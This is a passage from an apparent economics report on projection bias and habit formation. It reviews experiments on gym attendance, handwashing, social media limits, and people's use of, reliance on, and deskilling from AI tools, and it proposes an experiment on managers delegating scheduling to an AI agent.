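*α = 1 − 0.16 / 2.60 = 0.94.*

This estimate is probably unreliable. In *Comment on “Naiveté, Projection Bias, and Habit Formation in Gym Attendance”*, März (2019) reported that Acland and Levy misreported their statistical estimates and that the correct ones do not confirm a habit. If there was no habit, participants were right not to predict one. The final sample had only 111 people, so a small habit might have gone undetected, but α can't be measured without knowing how large the habit was.

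März's correction also changes how to interpret the second forecasts. If the paid month created no habit, the people who had just been to the gym eight times were wrong to predict more visits than the control group predicted. They may have been projecting their enthusiasm after a good month onto the weeks ahead.

Other evidence on whether payments create gym habits is mixed. Charness and Gneezy had earlier tried almost the same payment, and Acland and Levy's reanalysis of that earlier data gives a larger increase of 0.64 visits a week. But *Can Financial Incentives Help People Trying to Establish New Habits?* reports an experiment with 836 new members of a private gym, in which payments for going at least nine times in six weeks had no effect on later visits. Those payments raised attendance only moderately while they lasted, so members may not have exercised enough extra to form a habit.

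Both groups in Acland and Levy's experiment also overestimated how often they would go to the gym, by a factor of at least two even in the second round of forecasts. This finding does not depend on there being a habit. Acland and Levy attribute it to people not realising how strong their present bias will be. Writing a schedule, like going to the gym, takes effort first and brings the benefit later, so the manager could overestimate how many schedules she will write in the spring even if delegation leaves her tastes unchanged.

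### Washing hands before the inspectors come

Hussam, Rabbani and colleagues (2022), in *Rational Habit Formation*, used announcements to test for foresight in rural West Bengal. An earlier draft, *Habit Formation and Rational Addiction* (2017), describes the test in detail. The researchers gave households soap dispensers with a hidden sensor that recorded the time of every push. Two weeks later, they told some households that monitoring would begin on a set date about six weeks away. From that date, a surveyor would bring the mother a report every two weeks on the family's handwashing at dinnertime. Other households got the same monitoring without notice.

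Before the monitoring started, households that expected it washed their hands 39 percent more than those that did not, and the gap widened as the date approached. People would behave this way if washing today made washing easier later and they wanted to form the habit before monitoring began.

Reminders could also explain part of the difference. Surveyors repeated the date at every visit and wrote it on a sticker on the dispenser, which is a cue of the kind described in the previous section. Some families may also have felt watched already. Preparation alone would normally have a smaller effect than the thing people are preparing for, but the advance response was larger than the 23 percent by which monitoring raised washing compared with having only a dispenser. The two percentages may not be strictly comparable.

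In a parallel test, some households earned a ticket, exchangeable for household goods, for each day they washed before dinner. Those who learned in advance that the reward would triple washed no more beforehand than those who did not. They may have ignored their habit, or they may have had little to prepare for, since tripling the reward raised washing by only 8 percent when it came. So we can't tell from the lack of an early response whether they had foresight.

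The monitoring result is reasonable evidence that these households gave the future some weight, but it does not show how much. Even people with a high α should respond a little, as with smokers who cut down before a tax increase.

Handwashing also returned after the effect of rewards had faded, which the usual model of a habit stock can't easily explain. According to the American Economic Association's *Making healthy practices habitual* (2022), households that received feedback and tickets washed 62 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent for those with only a dispenser. After the rewards stopped, the difference disappeared over several months. The following winter, the households that had received rewards washed nearly twice as much as the others. A stock that has faded to nothing should not recover by itself, but the return of winter could have acted as a cue.

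### Paying people to use social media less

In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) ran both tests on the same people. In spring 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults with Android phones and had them install an app that recorded their screen time. The experiment covered Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, on which participants spent an average of 153 minutes a day. A randomly chosen quarter of participants learned that, starting in three weeks, they would earn $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use. The offer lasted three weeks, and text messages reminded them that cutting back before it began would earn nothing.

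The bonus reduced use by 56 minutes a day, or 39 percent, while it was in effect. Over the next three weeks, the bonus group still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the control group, and over the three weeks after that, 12 minutes less. So a period of lower use reduced later use, as one would expect of a habit.

Participants had foreseen this. Before the bonus began, they predicted that it would cut their use by 52 minutes a day and that the reduction would outlast the payments. If anything, they expected the reduction to last longer than it did. They had a small incentive to be accurate, since a forecast within 15 minutes of actual use could earn them up to $5.

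But participants barely acted on this knowledge. Reducing their use in the three weeks before the bonus would have weakened the habit and made the money easier to earn. Allcott and colleagues estimate that people who fully accounted for their habit would have cut their use by 16.1 minutes a day during that time. In the second half of the waiting period, participants cut it by only 2.0 minutes a day, or 12 percent of that amount.

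### The model behind the 12 percent

Allcott and colleagues' model can be written with the same letters as the earlier equation for smoking. Here c is time spent on the apps, and the habit stock follows

*s(t + 1) = ρ × [s(t) + c(t)].*

The parameter ρ (rho), between 0 and 1, sets how much of the stock survives from one three-week period to the next. Satisfaction in a period, net of cost, is

*u = a c − ½ b c² + k c s − h s − p c.*

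As before, k is the pull of the habit, and h is the direct harm that past use does today (h is negative if past use is beneficial). The bonus acts as a price p of $2.50 an hour, because users forgo that much for each hour they spend on the apps.

When the time comes to choose, the person maximises

*u + θc + α × (future satisfaction, given today's habit) + (1 − α) × (future satisfaction, given the habit she predicts).*

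θ (theta) is temptation, an extra pull she feels in the moment but would not endorse in advance. Today's use can affect the habit she predicts for later but not the one she already has. So only the last term, which has weight 1 − α, gives her a reason to cut back now for the sake of the future. When α is 1, she responds only to present prices and present habits.

The size and persistence of the effects determine the main parameters. In the simplest version, with α set to 1, lower use while the bonus lasts reduces use in the following period by 19/56, or about 0.34 minutes for every minute. The rate at which the stock survives is

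*ρ = 12/19 − 19/56 ≈ 0.3.*

The estimate of α comes from the waiting period. It is 0.90 in a full version of the model, so participants behaved as if only about a tenth of their habit would form.

Allcott and colleagues excluded the first half of the three-week waiting period when calculating this figure. Including it gives a lower α. Over the whole three weeks, the bonus group cut its use by 5.1 minutes a day, about a third of the full response. The exclusion was reasonable, because people preparing for the bonus should cut back more as it approaches, but most of the reduction came early. Hearing about the bonus may have briefly made people think about their phones. The bonus group had also been using the apps slightly less in the days before the announcement, which suggests that chance played a part.

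A more serious doubt is whether preparing was worth the effort. Cutting back early was worth at most about $2 per person over the three weeks, according to a rough calculation from Allcott and colleagues' estimates. Participants might have noticed this opportunity and sensibly decided not to take it. The manager has far more at stake when she delegates her hiring, so she might give her habit more weight than they did.

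### Asking for limits

The experiment also tested whether people expect to use social media more than they would like. A randomly chosen 60 percent of participants could set a daily time limit for each app on their phone. Changes to a limit took effect the next day, so participants could not raise a limit as soon as they reached it. Most of them could "snooze" the limit to get more time, though usually after a delay of several minutes.

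Setting a limit was optional and unpaid, but 89 percent of participants set one that would have restricted their earlier use, and 78 percent still had one in the final weeks. On average, access to the limits reduced use by 22 minutes a day, or 16 percent, over 12 weeks. Participants were willing to give up an average of $4.20 to keep access for three weeks. In a policy brief also called *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) interpret this as demand for a *commitment device*, something that restricts a person's later choices.

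Neither Becker and Murphy's rational planner nor a person whose only bias is projection bias would pay for a limit on their own future behavior, because both expect to keep to their plans. People who do pay must expect to be tempted by something they do not now want to do.

People seem to foresee most, but not all, of that temptation. The control group underestimated its own use by 6.1 minutes a day, or about 4 percent, even though the researchers had just told participants how much they had used the apps over the previous three weeks. Allcott and colleagues calculate that participants underestimated temptation by about a quarter, assuming that the limits removed it completely.

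Only about 5 percent of participants had been using an app to restrict their phone use before the study, and the surveys guided them through setting limits that matched their own ideal, so the result doesn't show that people generally seek out limits. Participants also didn't follow their limits strictly, mainly because they snoozed them. Applied to their earlier use, the limits would have cut it by 53 minutes a day, more than twice the actual reduction.

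The effect of the limits shrank slightly over the 12 weeks, which is also a problem for the model. If lower use weakens the habit, the effect should have grown. People may have lost motivation, or the habit may respond differently to limits than to payments.

More than half of participants already thought they used their phones too much. The manager has no such complaint in October, when she has barely used the agent. She would ask for a lock on it only if she expected to want the wrong thing in January.

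### A correct forecast that changes nothing

In Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin's 2003 model, projection bias distorts people's choices and their forecasts of their own behaviour. To fit their results, Allcott and colleagues had to keep the projection bias parameter, α, in the formula for choices but remove it from the formula for forecasts. In the revised model, people predict their later use as if they had no projection bias, then choose as if the habit would hardly form.

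The difference matters to the manager even if it does not change what she does. Suppose again that only four ordinary periods follow the busy quarter. Keeping control is then worth 8 to her, and delegating is worth 0. Once she has delegated, resuming control is no longer worthwhile.

Now suppose her α is 0.7. Under the 2003 model, she expects to take the work back in January and values delegating and then resuming at 10.7. This is more than 8, so she hands over the work. She tells her firm that she will take it back, but her prediction is wrong.

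In Allcott and colleagues' version, she correctly predicts that she will leave the work with the agent. But when she decides, she gives a weight of 0.7 to the spring her present tastes imply, in which she decides for herself for four periods worth 4 each, and only 0.3 to the spring she predicts, which is worth 0. She therefore values delegating at 0.7 × 16 = 11.2 and again hands over the work. If her firm asks whether she will take it back, she says she probably won't, but she hasn't let that prediction affect her decision.

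A firm that checked forecasts against outcomes would catch only the first mistake. Because the inattentive manager had predicted January perfectly, the firm might conclude that she had taken the consequences into account when she chose. Telling her that most managers never take the work back would not help much either, because she already knows that she won't.

People can also fail to account for their own later choices when no habit is involved. In *Noisy Foresight* (2026), Anujit Chakraborty and Chad Kendall gave participants a dollar and asked how much of it to leave in a risky investment. Participants then learned how the investment had done and could withdraw their money. The option to withdraw should have made them comfortable investing more, as the University of Miami's *Why people struggle to predict their own future decisions* explains. But about 60 percent changed their investment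 in response to the size of a possible loss, even though they would withdraw before taking it. When the time came, they almost always withdrew correctly, but they learned very little from seeing themselves do so over 20 or more rounds.

In the best-fitting model, people act as if their later self might make mistakes, and they tend to give less weight to imagined future payoffs. If the manager would certainly dismiss a bad agent in January, but decided in October as if she might be stuck with it, she would delegate too little, which is the opposite of the effect of inattention to habit. The experiment involved one dollar and a choice moments later, so it is better evidence that people overlook their own future choices than of how they would handle a job.

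### From phones to work

Allcott and colleagues' participants had answered an online advertisement and agreed to have their phones tracked, and they were younger, better educated and more often female than American adults overall. The experiment took place early in the coronavirus pandemic, when 88 percent of participants said they were using their phones more than before. The researchers found no clear sign that this had changed people's self-control, and the effect of the time limits stayed fairly stable as the pandemic developed. But the apps have changed since 2020, particularly with the spread of short videos.

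Using social media is also a leisure activity, and giving up an hour of it mostly affects the user. The schedule the manager writes herself affects forty other people, and her boss may notice if it is late. Someone who ignores a habit in her free time might pay more attention to it at work, where colleagues ask about her plans and she has to make decisions by a deadline. She might also pay less attention, because the agent spares her work she never enjoyed.

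Experience may matter more than either of these differences. Allcott and colleagues asked people to predict how a familiar habit would weaken, and most of these people had probably stopped using their phones for a while and resumed many times. The manager has to predict how a new habit will form. Acland and Levy's gym-goers were closer to the manager's position, since they had not been exercising regularly. They did not predict a habit, but it is unclear whether they formed one.

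## Do people predict how much they will use AI?

The phone users in the previous section predicted their behaviour fairly well, but their habit was already years old. AI is newer to most people, and they seem to use it more than they say they would. The best evidence comes from *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), which reports three preregistered studies with 2,691 participants in the United States. The tasks were simple, such as adding 27 and 56 or finding a spelling mistake. The AI was GPT-4o, a 2024 model, in a chat box below the answer space.

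### What people said and what others did

In the first study, 498 people did four tasks each and could ask the chatbot for help at any time, which they did on 47 percent of tasks. Other people read the same tasks without doing them and said how they would prefer to complete each one. They chose AI for only 33 percent. The gap was wider for the easier tasks (20 percent chosen, 38 percent used) than for the harder ones (46 percent chosen, 57 percent used). For five of the tasks, almost nobody said they would want AI, yet between 21 and 54 percent of people used it, including more than half of those who had to find another word for "enjoy".

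If the two groups were alike, at least 14 in every 100 choices differed from what people would have said beforehand. The true number could be much higher, because someone who says "AI" and then works alone cancels out someone who does the reverse. Yu and colleagues used separate groups because people who have just stated a preference may try to act consistently with it. But this means we can't tell whether most people were slightly wrong or a few were very wrong.

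A bigger problem is that the question was about how people would *prefer* to complete the task, rather than how they expected to complete it. Someone may prefer to do a sum in her head and still expect to ask the chatbot. Many of the phone users wanted to use their phones less and correctly predicted that they wouldn't. People may also have said what they thought they ought to do, as the office workers may have done when they chose fruit a week ahead. So the 14-point gap is between preferences and behaviour, and a forecast might have been closer to what people did.

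The groups also differed in that only those doing the tasks had a chat box in front of them, which could act as a cue to use AI. One participant in the third study explained, "I used AI because it was there."

### Expecting AI to be faster than it is

In the second study, people expected AI to save them an average of 55.7 seconds per task. The researchers randomly assigned other people to work alone or with the chatbot, and those with the chatbot were only 7.5 seconds faster, a difference that could be due to chance. On the easier tasks, they were 10 seconds slower.

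People predicted fairly accurately how long they would take without AI: they expected 99 seconds and took 93.7 on average. With AI, they expected to take 43.3 seconds but took 86.2, and they spent more than half of that time writing the prompt. An agent that already had access to the manager's calendar would hardly need a prompt, so it might save her as much time as she expects.

In the second study, people randomly assigned to use the chatbot rated their work 0.62 points less demanding on a seven-point scale than people who worked alone, though the predicted saving was 0.90. Yu and colleagues report no saving in effort, but that result comes from the first study, where people chose when to use AI and may have used it on the tasks they found hardest. The second study gives better evidence because it assigned people at random. Using a chatbot that is no faster can still be sensible for someone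 who wants easier work.

These mistaken beliefs help explain why people use AI so much, but not why they use it more than they said they would, because people who believe AI is fast should also be more likely to say they would use it. Yet people who expected AI to cut their time by more than half still preferred to do two-thirds of the tasks alone. They may have valued doing the work themselves, or not cared about saving a minute.

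### Does using AI once lead to using it again?

In the third study, 592 people started by doing two tasks with the chatbot, doing two tasks alone, or filling in a personality questionnaire. Everyone then did two easy tasks and could choose whether to use AI. Those who had started with the chatbot used it on 44.5 percent of these tasks, compared with 27.7 percent for those who had started alone. People who had worked alone used AI about as often as those who had filled in the questionnaire, so the gap arose because starting with AI increased later use, not because working alone reduced it.

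People who had started with the chatbot were also less likely to agree that working alone was faster, even though those who chose AI took about 7 seconds longer. Yu and colleagues suggest a loop in which using AI makes people overestimate its speed, which leads them to use it more. However, Yu and colleagues asked about speed only after the last task, so some people may have kept using the chatbot out of inertia (one explained, "I was already using the chatbot") and then decided that it must have been quicker.

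Other research also suggests that beliefs about an AI carry over from one task to another. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, participants moved between unrelated kinds of task on which the AI's accuracy differed. When their estimate of its accuracy was 10 points higher at the end of one kind of task, their estimate at the start of the next was 3 to 4 points higher. If the manager's beliefs carry over in the same way, a run of good schedules could make her trust the agent more with her budgets, whether or not it is good at budgets.

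But people can also delegate more without trusting the AI more. In *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026), the odds that participants would choose a stronger form of delegation rose by about 22 percent with each successive video task, although their trust in the AI showed no such trend. They may have been getting tired or learning the task. Their choice had no effect on the next task, so they were only stating an intention. *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026) reports a similar trend in actual use. Over three rounds of questions about videos, more and more participants asked the AI without first watching the relevant part of the video.

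### Is this projection bias?

To test for projection bias, researchers need to have people predict their future tastes, change their state, and compare their new tastes with the prediction. Yu and colleagues' first study had something like a forecast, but nobody became used to AI between the forecast and the choice. Their third study changed people's recent experience but did not include a forecast.

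Suppose they had asked. Before the third study, participants might have predicted that starting with AI would raise later use from 27.7 percent to 32 percent, when in fact it rose to 44.5. They would have missed about three-quarters of the change:

*(44.5 − 32) / (44.5 − 27.7) = 0.74.*

The apparent α of 0.74 would measure projection bias only if the change came from taste. If people used AI more because they wrongly believed it was faster, they would have mispredicted their beliefs. Researchers could check this by showing participants how long they took with each method. If the carryover then disappeared, a wrong belief about speed was probably the cause. If it remained, inertia or a change in taste would be more likely.

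The carryover may also have been too brief to matter for the manager. All the tasks took place in one session, so we don't know whether the participants were any keener on AI the next day.

A different form of projection bias could explain the gap in the first study. People who had only read the tasks might have underestimated how tedious doing them would be, as a rested student underestimates how unpleasant studying will become. But in the second study people *overestimated* the effort of working alone, which should have made them say they wanted more AI.

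### Mistaking one's reasons for using AI

People can also mispredict their future use of AI because they misunderstand why they use it now. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026) asked 50 people who regularly handle work email to compare pairs of imaginary emails and choose which one they would rather have AI draft. The emails varied in urgency, the effort needed to write them, the sender's importance and whether they were routine. Participants strongly preferred help with emails that took more effort, and urgency made no detectable difference overall. But when they later ranked the four factors by importance, they put urgency first on average.

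The manager could make the same mistake. She believes she is delegating because the quarter is busy, so she expects to stop when it ends. If she is really delegating because schedules are tiresome to write, she will still have that reason in January. She would then mispredict her behaviour even though her tastes had not changed.

The evidence for this mistake is weaker than the title suggests. On average, participants ranked urgency (2.06) and effort (2.18) as nearly equally important. Rules based on participants' stated rankings predicted 57.7 percent of their choices, rules that weighted all four factors equally predicted 58.9 percent, and rules based on their earlier choices predicted 61.3 percent. Participants also never used an AI tool, so the study compares hypothetical choices with people's explanations of them.

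Their explanations did change over time. When people justified each choice as they made it, about 20 percent of their reasons mentioned urgency or time pressure. When they looked back at the end, 66 percent of them mentioned it. A firm that asks its managers months later why they began to delegate might therefore get answers that overstate the role of deadlines.

### Expecting the AI to share one's tastes

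People may also project their tastes onto the AI. In He, Shorrer and Xia (2025), *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, participants made choices about taking risks, waiting for money, sharing money and playing strategic games. They then predicted what GPT-4o would choose on behalf of a human user, with a bonus for close predictions. For every problem, their average prediction was much closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. Each person's predictions also resembled their own choices, which the researchers call *self projection*.

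They use a simple model to show how this could lead to too much delegation. Suppose a typical manager would keep 10 percent of the budget in reserve, but our manager wants 20 percent. The agent does what the typical manager would want. If her loss is the square of the gap between the reserve she wants and the one she gets, in percentage points, she loses 10² = 100 by delegating. But if she expects the agent to move halfway towards her preference, she expects a reserve of 15 percent and a loss of 5² = 25, a quarter of the actual loss.

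This mistake is about the agent's choices, whereas projection bias in the rest of this report is about one's own future tastes. The two can also have opposite effects in January. A manager who wrongly expected the agent to share her tastes may be disappointed by its budgets and want to take back the budgeting sooner than she planned. Projection bias would make her want it back less than she planned. If she had both biases, they could partly cancel out, and her forecast might happen to be right.

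Disappointment might not correct the first mistake quickly, though. He and colleagues found no evidence that people with more experience of generative AI predicted its choices better. The researchers did not ask anyone to delegate a decision, so the claim that self-projection causes too much delegation rests on their model.

### What happens over several weeks?

Experiments lasting several weeks have mostly studied emotional conversation and companionship, where people's later wishes can change for reasons unrelated to delegating work.

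Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, ran two experiments in which participants first said whether they would rather describe an emotional experience to an AI or to a human stranger. The researchers then randomly assigned them to talk to one or the other for five minutes, using GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other. Afterwards, 70.1 percent of those who had talked to an AI said they would choose an AI in future, compared with 45.5 percent of those who had talked to a person.

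That difference seems to come more from the human conversations than from the AI ones. Based on the numbers in each group, about 68 percent of those assigned to an AI had wanted one at the start, so their preference barely changed. Among those assigned to a person, the share who wanted an AI fell from about 62 percent to 45.5 percent. Many had expected a stranger to be more judgmental than the stranger was. The comparison is rough because the second question was about future experiences, but it suggests that talking to a person can change people's minds. In Yu and colleagues' study, by contrast, working alone for two tasks did not reduce later AI use.

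Shi and colleagues also had 981 people talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The share who would choose AI to discuss personal issues rose by 11.6 percentage points among those assigned personal topics and fell slightly among those assigned impersonal topics. Daily use alone did not make people want AI for a different purpose, which gives some reason to doubt that delegating schedules would make the manager want to delegate hiring. However, the study measured only stated preferences and had no group that went without AI.

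People may also come to want AI more while enjoying it less. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), about 2,000 British adults talked to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks. The researchers altered an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, to make some versions warm and sociable and others cold and formal. At first, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the difference was only 4 points. Yet people who had used the warm versions ended the month more intent on seeking AI companionship in future. Sadness at the end of conversations also rose for everyone, mostly in the last week, when people were about to lose access.

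If delegation had a similar effect, the manager might dread losing the agent even though she no longer particularly liked using it. Asking her in January how much she enjoys delegating would then be a poor way to predict whether she will resume control.

Kirk and colleagues classify 23 percent of participants as wanting the AI more while liking it less. About a quarter would land in that group if the two ratings rose and fell at random, so the share is not striking by itself. The comparison between randomly assigned versions of the AI is better evidence. For every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more person landed in the group.

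*Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) describes a five-week experiment in 2024 in which some participants used ChatGPT Plus, Copilot Pro, Gemini Advanced or Pi for at least 10 minutes a day, for example to talk through personal struggles. These participants reported more attachment to the AI and more satisfaction, but no measurable increase in dependence. Five weeks may be too short for dependence to develop, or people may not notice it in themselves.

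Studies of agents are closer to the manager's case, but those available are small or short. In *DoubleAgents* (2025), people used a system that plans and sends emails for event organisers. With repeated use, their comfort with letting it draft emails rose from about 5.7 to nearly 6.8 out of 7. They were also refining how the system worked, so they may have become more comfortable because it had improved. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) gave 20 students one session each with OpenClaw, an agent that can send emails, write files and run commands. One session can show how people first decide what to hand over, but not whether they get used to delegating.

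### The missing experiment

The table shows what the main studies asked beforehand and what they recorded later.

| Study | AI | Length | What people stated beforehand | What researchers recorded later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues, first study | GPT-4o in a chat box | One session | A preference, stated by different people | Actual use |
| Yu and colleagues, third study | GPT-4o in a chat box | One session | Nothing | Actual use |
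| Shi and colleagues, long study | ChatGPT, by text or voice | 28 days | Their current preference | Their new stated preference |
| Kirk and colleagues | Altered Llama-3.1-70B chatbots | Four weeks | Their current intentions | Their new intentions, and whether they said goodbye to the AI |

None of them asked people to forecast how using AI would change what they wanted and then compared the forecast with a choice that cost them something. An experiment could do this with several hundred managers who write their own weekly schedules:

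1. In week 0, each manager states the most she would pay to write next week's schedule herself instead of leaving it to an agent. If she would rather leave it to the agent, she states the least she would accept to write it, which counts as a negative price.
2. She also predicts what her price will be in week 12, once supposing that she delegates until then and once supposing that she doesn't.
3. The researchers randomly assign half the managers to delegate every schedule for 12 weeks. The others carry on writing their own.
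4. In week 12, everyone states her price again, and some of the choices are carried out for real money.

To give managers a reason to forecast carefully, the researchers could make the week-0 prediction binding for a few people chosen at random, as Loewenstein and Adler did with mugs. For everyone else, they would compare it with the week-12 price. Suppose a manager would pay $20 to write the schedule in week 0 and predicts that she would still pay $14 after delegating. In week 12, she will write it only if someone pays her $5. Then

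*α = (−5 − 14) / (−5 − 20) = 0.76.*

The managers who kept writing their own schedules would be the control group, as in the gym experiment. Their results would show how much prices and forecasts had changed for other reasons, such as a busy season.

The price would still reflect the manager's skill and her trust in the agent as well as her tastes. The researchers could keep the same version of the agent throughout and have an expert bring every schedule up to the same standard before anyone used it. The manager would then have no reason to choose the agent because she thought it wrote better schedules. She might still find the work harder because she was out of practice. This is plausible because *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) found that people were less persistent without AI after using it. A timed test before and after the 12 weeks would help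 estimate how much of the extra effort came from lost skill.

The same managers could help test the second error in the earlier numerical example, where someone used to delegating underestimates how much she would come to like deciding again. After week 12, the researchers would ask the delegating managers to predict their price after six weeks back in control. They would then pay a random half to take back control for those six weeks and ask for their price again. If the price rose more than these managers had predicted, they had underestimated how far their taste for deciding would recover.

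People who know that an arrangement will soon end may not get used to it, as happened with patients whose colostomies might be reversed. So the researchers should tell some of the delegating managers that they can keep the agent for as long as they like. They should also ask everyone what they *expect* to do as well as what they would prefer, to avoid the ambiguity in Yu and colleagues' first study. A firm that is already introducing an agent could run much of this experiment by randomly choosing which departments get it first.

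## When people will not work without AI, what has changed?

In August 2025, METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, began an experiment in which experienced developers had to do some of their work without AI. In February, METR (2026) reported that more and more developers did not want to work without it. Their tastes may have changed, but lost skill, better AI or mistaken beliefs about how much AI helps could also explain their reluctance.

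### The tasks developers held back

METR collected data on more than 800 tasks from 57 open-source developers with a median of ten years' experience. The developers chose and described their tasks, and METR then decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. In surveys, 30 to 50 percent of developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer completed none of their no-AI tasks. METR also struggled to recruit and keep developers because more of them said they would not want to do half their work without AI.

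METR ran a second productivity study, although The Next Web's *Developers won't work without AI anymore* claimed that it could not repeat the first. METR believes that only a minority of developers and tasks were missing from it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which it thinks made developers more selective.

A simple calculation shows why it is hard to identify the cause. Suppose a task takes a developer A hours with AI and B hours without. Each extra hour of work costs her $100 in lost time, and she would pay e dollars to avoid the unpleasantness of an hour without AI. If she holds the task back, she does it with AI and METR pays her nothing. If she submits it, there is an even chance that she must do it without AI. When METR pays p dollars an hour, submitting the task gains her an average of

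*½ × pA + ½ × [pB − 100 × (B − A) − eB].*

At first, A is 6, B is 10 and e is 0. The table shows what she expects to gain if one thing changes.

| What changes | Gain at $50 an hour | Gain at $150 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $200 | $1,000 |
| Usefulness: better AI cuts A to 2 | −$100 | $500 |
| Belief: she wrongly thinks A has fallen to 2 | −$100 | $500 |
| Skill: she is out of practice, so B rises to 20 | −$50 | $1,250 |
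| Taste: work without AI feels worse, so e rises to 50 | −$50 | $750 |

Any of the four changes would lead her to withhold the task at $50 an hour, but none would at $150. Losing skill raises her gain at $150 because METR pays by the hour. We therefore can't tell from the missing tasks which change took place, and METR might have received many of them at the old rate.

METR attributes developers' reluctance to work without AI mainly to their expecting more from it. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but would take 20 hours by hand. These expectations depend on both how useful AI is and what developers believe about it.

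AI had probably become more useful. In METR's first study in early 2025, tasks took 19 percent longer with AI. In the second, developers who had also taken part in the first needed an estimated 18 percent less time with AI, and new recruits needed 4 percent less. Both estimates are uncertain enough that AI may have made no difference. But the tasks missing from the second study were probably the ones where AI helped most, so the true savings may be larger.

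Developers can also be wrong about how much time AI saves. According to Fortune magazine, the 16 developers in the first study expected AI to speed them up, but it slowed them down.

AI may also lead people to take on different work. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April about how much more value they created with AI, rather than how much time they saved. The median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times as much value, although METR gives reasons to doubt the size of these gains. A researcher might, for example, use AI to build an interactive dashboard that she would not have thought worth building by hand. She might then refuse to build the next one by hand even though her tastes and skills have not changed.

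One hint of a change in taste is a developer's comparison of working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. Being used to the car suggests a habit, but walking across a city is slow even for someone who has never taken an Uber. METR did not test whether the developers had become worse at programming without AI, so its study provides little evidence about skill.

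### Skipping problems and getting them wrong

Randomized experiments can separate willingness from skill more clearly. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* describes three, with 1,222 participants in total. In the first, people worked on 15 fraction problems, and a randomly chosen group could ask GPT-5 for the answers to the first 12. The researchers then removed the AI without warning, and everyone did the last three problems alone. The second experiment repeated this with a better design, and the third used reading comprehension. Each session took about 15 minutes or less.

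The table shows how people did on the final three problems. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

| Experiment | Earlier problems | Solved | Skipped | Solved, of those attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fractions | With AI | 57% | 20% | 71% |
| | Without AI | 74% | 11% | 83% |
| 2. Fractions | With AI | 71% | 10% | 79% |
| | Without AI | 77% | 7% | 83% |
| 3. Reading | With AI | 76% | 8% | 83% |
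| | Without AI | 89% | 1% | 90% |

Wrong answers carried no penalty and pay did not depend on the score, so someone who wanted to try but lacked the skill could still guess. The researchers therefore treat skipping as a sign of low motivation. But skipping can also reflect low confidence, because someone who expects to fail has less reason to try.

The share of problems solved mainly measures skill, but it also depends on willingness, since a skipped problem counts as unsolved. If the AI group had skipped as rarely as the other group and had done equally well on the extra problems, the gap in the share solved would have been about two-fifths smaller in each experiment. The rest of the gap could come from lower skill or less effort.

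The first experiment probably exaggerates both effects. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than 3 of the first 12 problems, but people in the AI group could pass this test by copying the AI's answers. Together with an attention check, the rule removed 26 percent of the people working without AI and only 3 percent of the AI group. If the groups were equally able at the start, about a quarter of those who remained in the AI group would have failed without help. If these people solved almost none of the last three problems, they would account for the whole gap between the groups in solving problems.

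In the second experiment, the researchers fixed this by testing everyone on easy fractions before introducing the AI. The gap in solving shrank from 17 points to 6 but remained statistically significant. The gap in skipping shrank from 9 points to 3 and could be due to chance. Both gaps were significant in the reading experiment, but its final sample had only 168 people. There is therefore fairly good evidence that a short session with AI lowers performance immediately afterwards, but weaker evidence that it makes people less willing to try.

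Lower performance does not necessarily mean that people lost a skill. The group without AI had just practised on a dozen fraction problems. People get better at fractions with practice, and the AI group may have missed this improvement. Missing one evening of practice matters less for the manager, who has been writing schedules for years, though missing a whole quarter might matter more.

How people used the AI seemed to affect how they did later. In the second experiment, people who said they mainly asked for answers later solved 65 percent of the problems and skipped 13 percent, while those who said they mainly asked for hints solved 76 percent and skipped 5 percent. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) similarly reports that people who stayed mentally involved while using AI did better alone afterwards.

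Neither study shows that asking for hints protects people, because participants chose how to use the AI. People who said they didn't use it at all solved 89 percent, compared with 77 percent for the group that had no access to it. Neither group had the AI's help, so the people who declined it were probably more able or more motivated to begin with.

The researchers suggest two reasons why people might give up sooner. First, after watching AI finish tasks in seconds, people may expect tasks to take less time, so working without it feels like more effort, which would be a change in taste. Second, people who rarely struggle with a problem may not learn what they are capable of, which would leave them with a wrong belief about their skill. Participants may also have been annoyed at losing the AI without warning. The researchers tested them immediately, so the effect might have disappeared by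 the next day.

### Doctors who had used AI

Evidence from experienced professionals is closer to the manager's case. During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, and AI can highlight possible growths on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, examined how often doctors in Poland found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, without this help. The doctors found at least one in 28.4 percent of colonoscopies before their centres introduced AI, and in 22.4 percent of those done without AI afterwards.

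Missed early training can't explain this fall, because each doctor had already performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, according to The Hospitalist, a medical news publication. The doctors may have kept their skill but searched less carefully because they had got used to waiting for the AI to highlight growths. The researchers concluded that AI may have had a negative effect on "endoscopist behaviour", HMP Global Learning Network reports.

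Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, summarize several published objections to the study:

- The patients before and after differed in ways that affect how often doctors find adenomas.
- The researchers did not report how long doctors spent looking.
- The study covered only 19 doctors.
- The number of adenomas per colonoscopy and the detection of advanced growths did not fall significantly.

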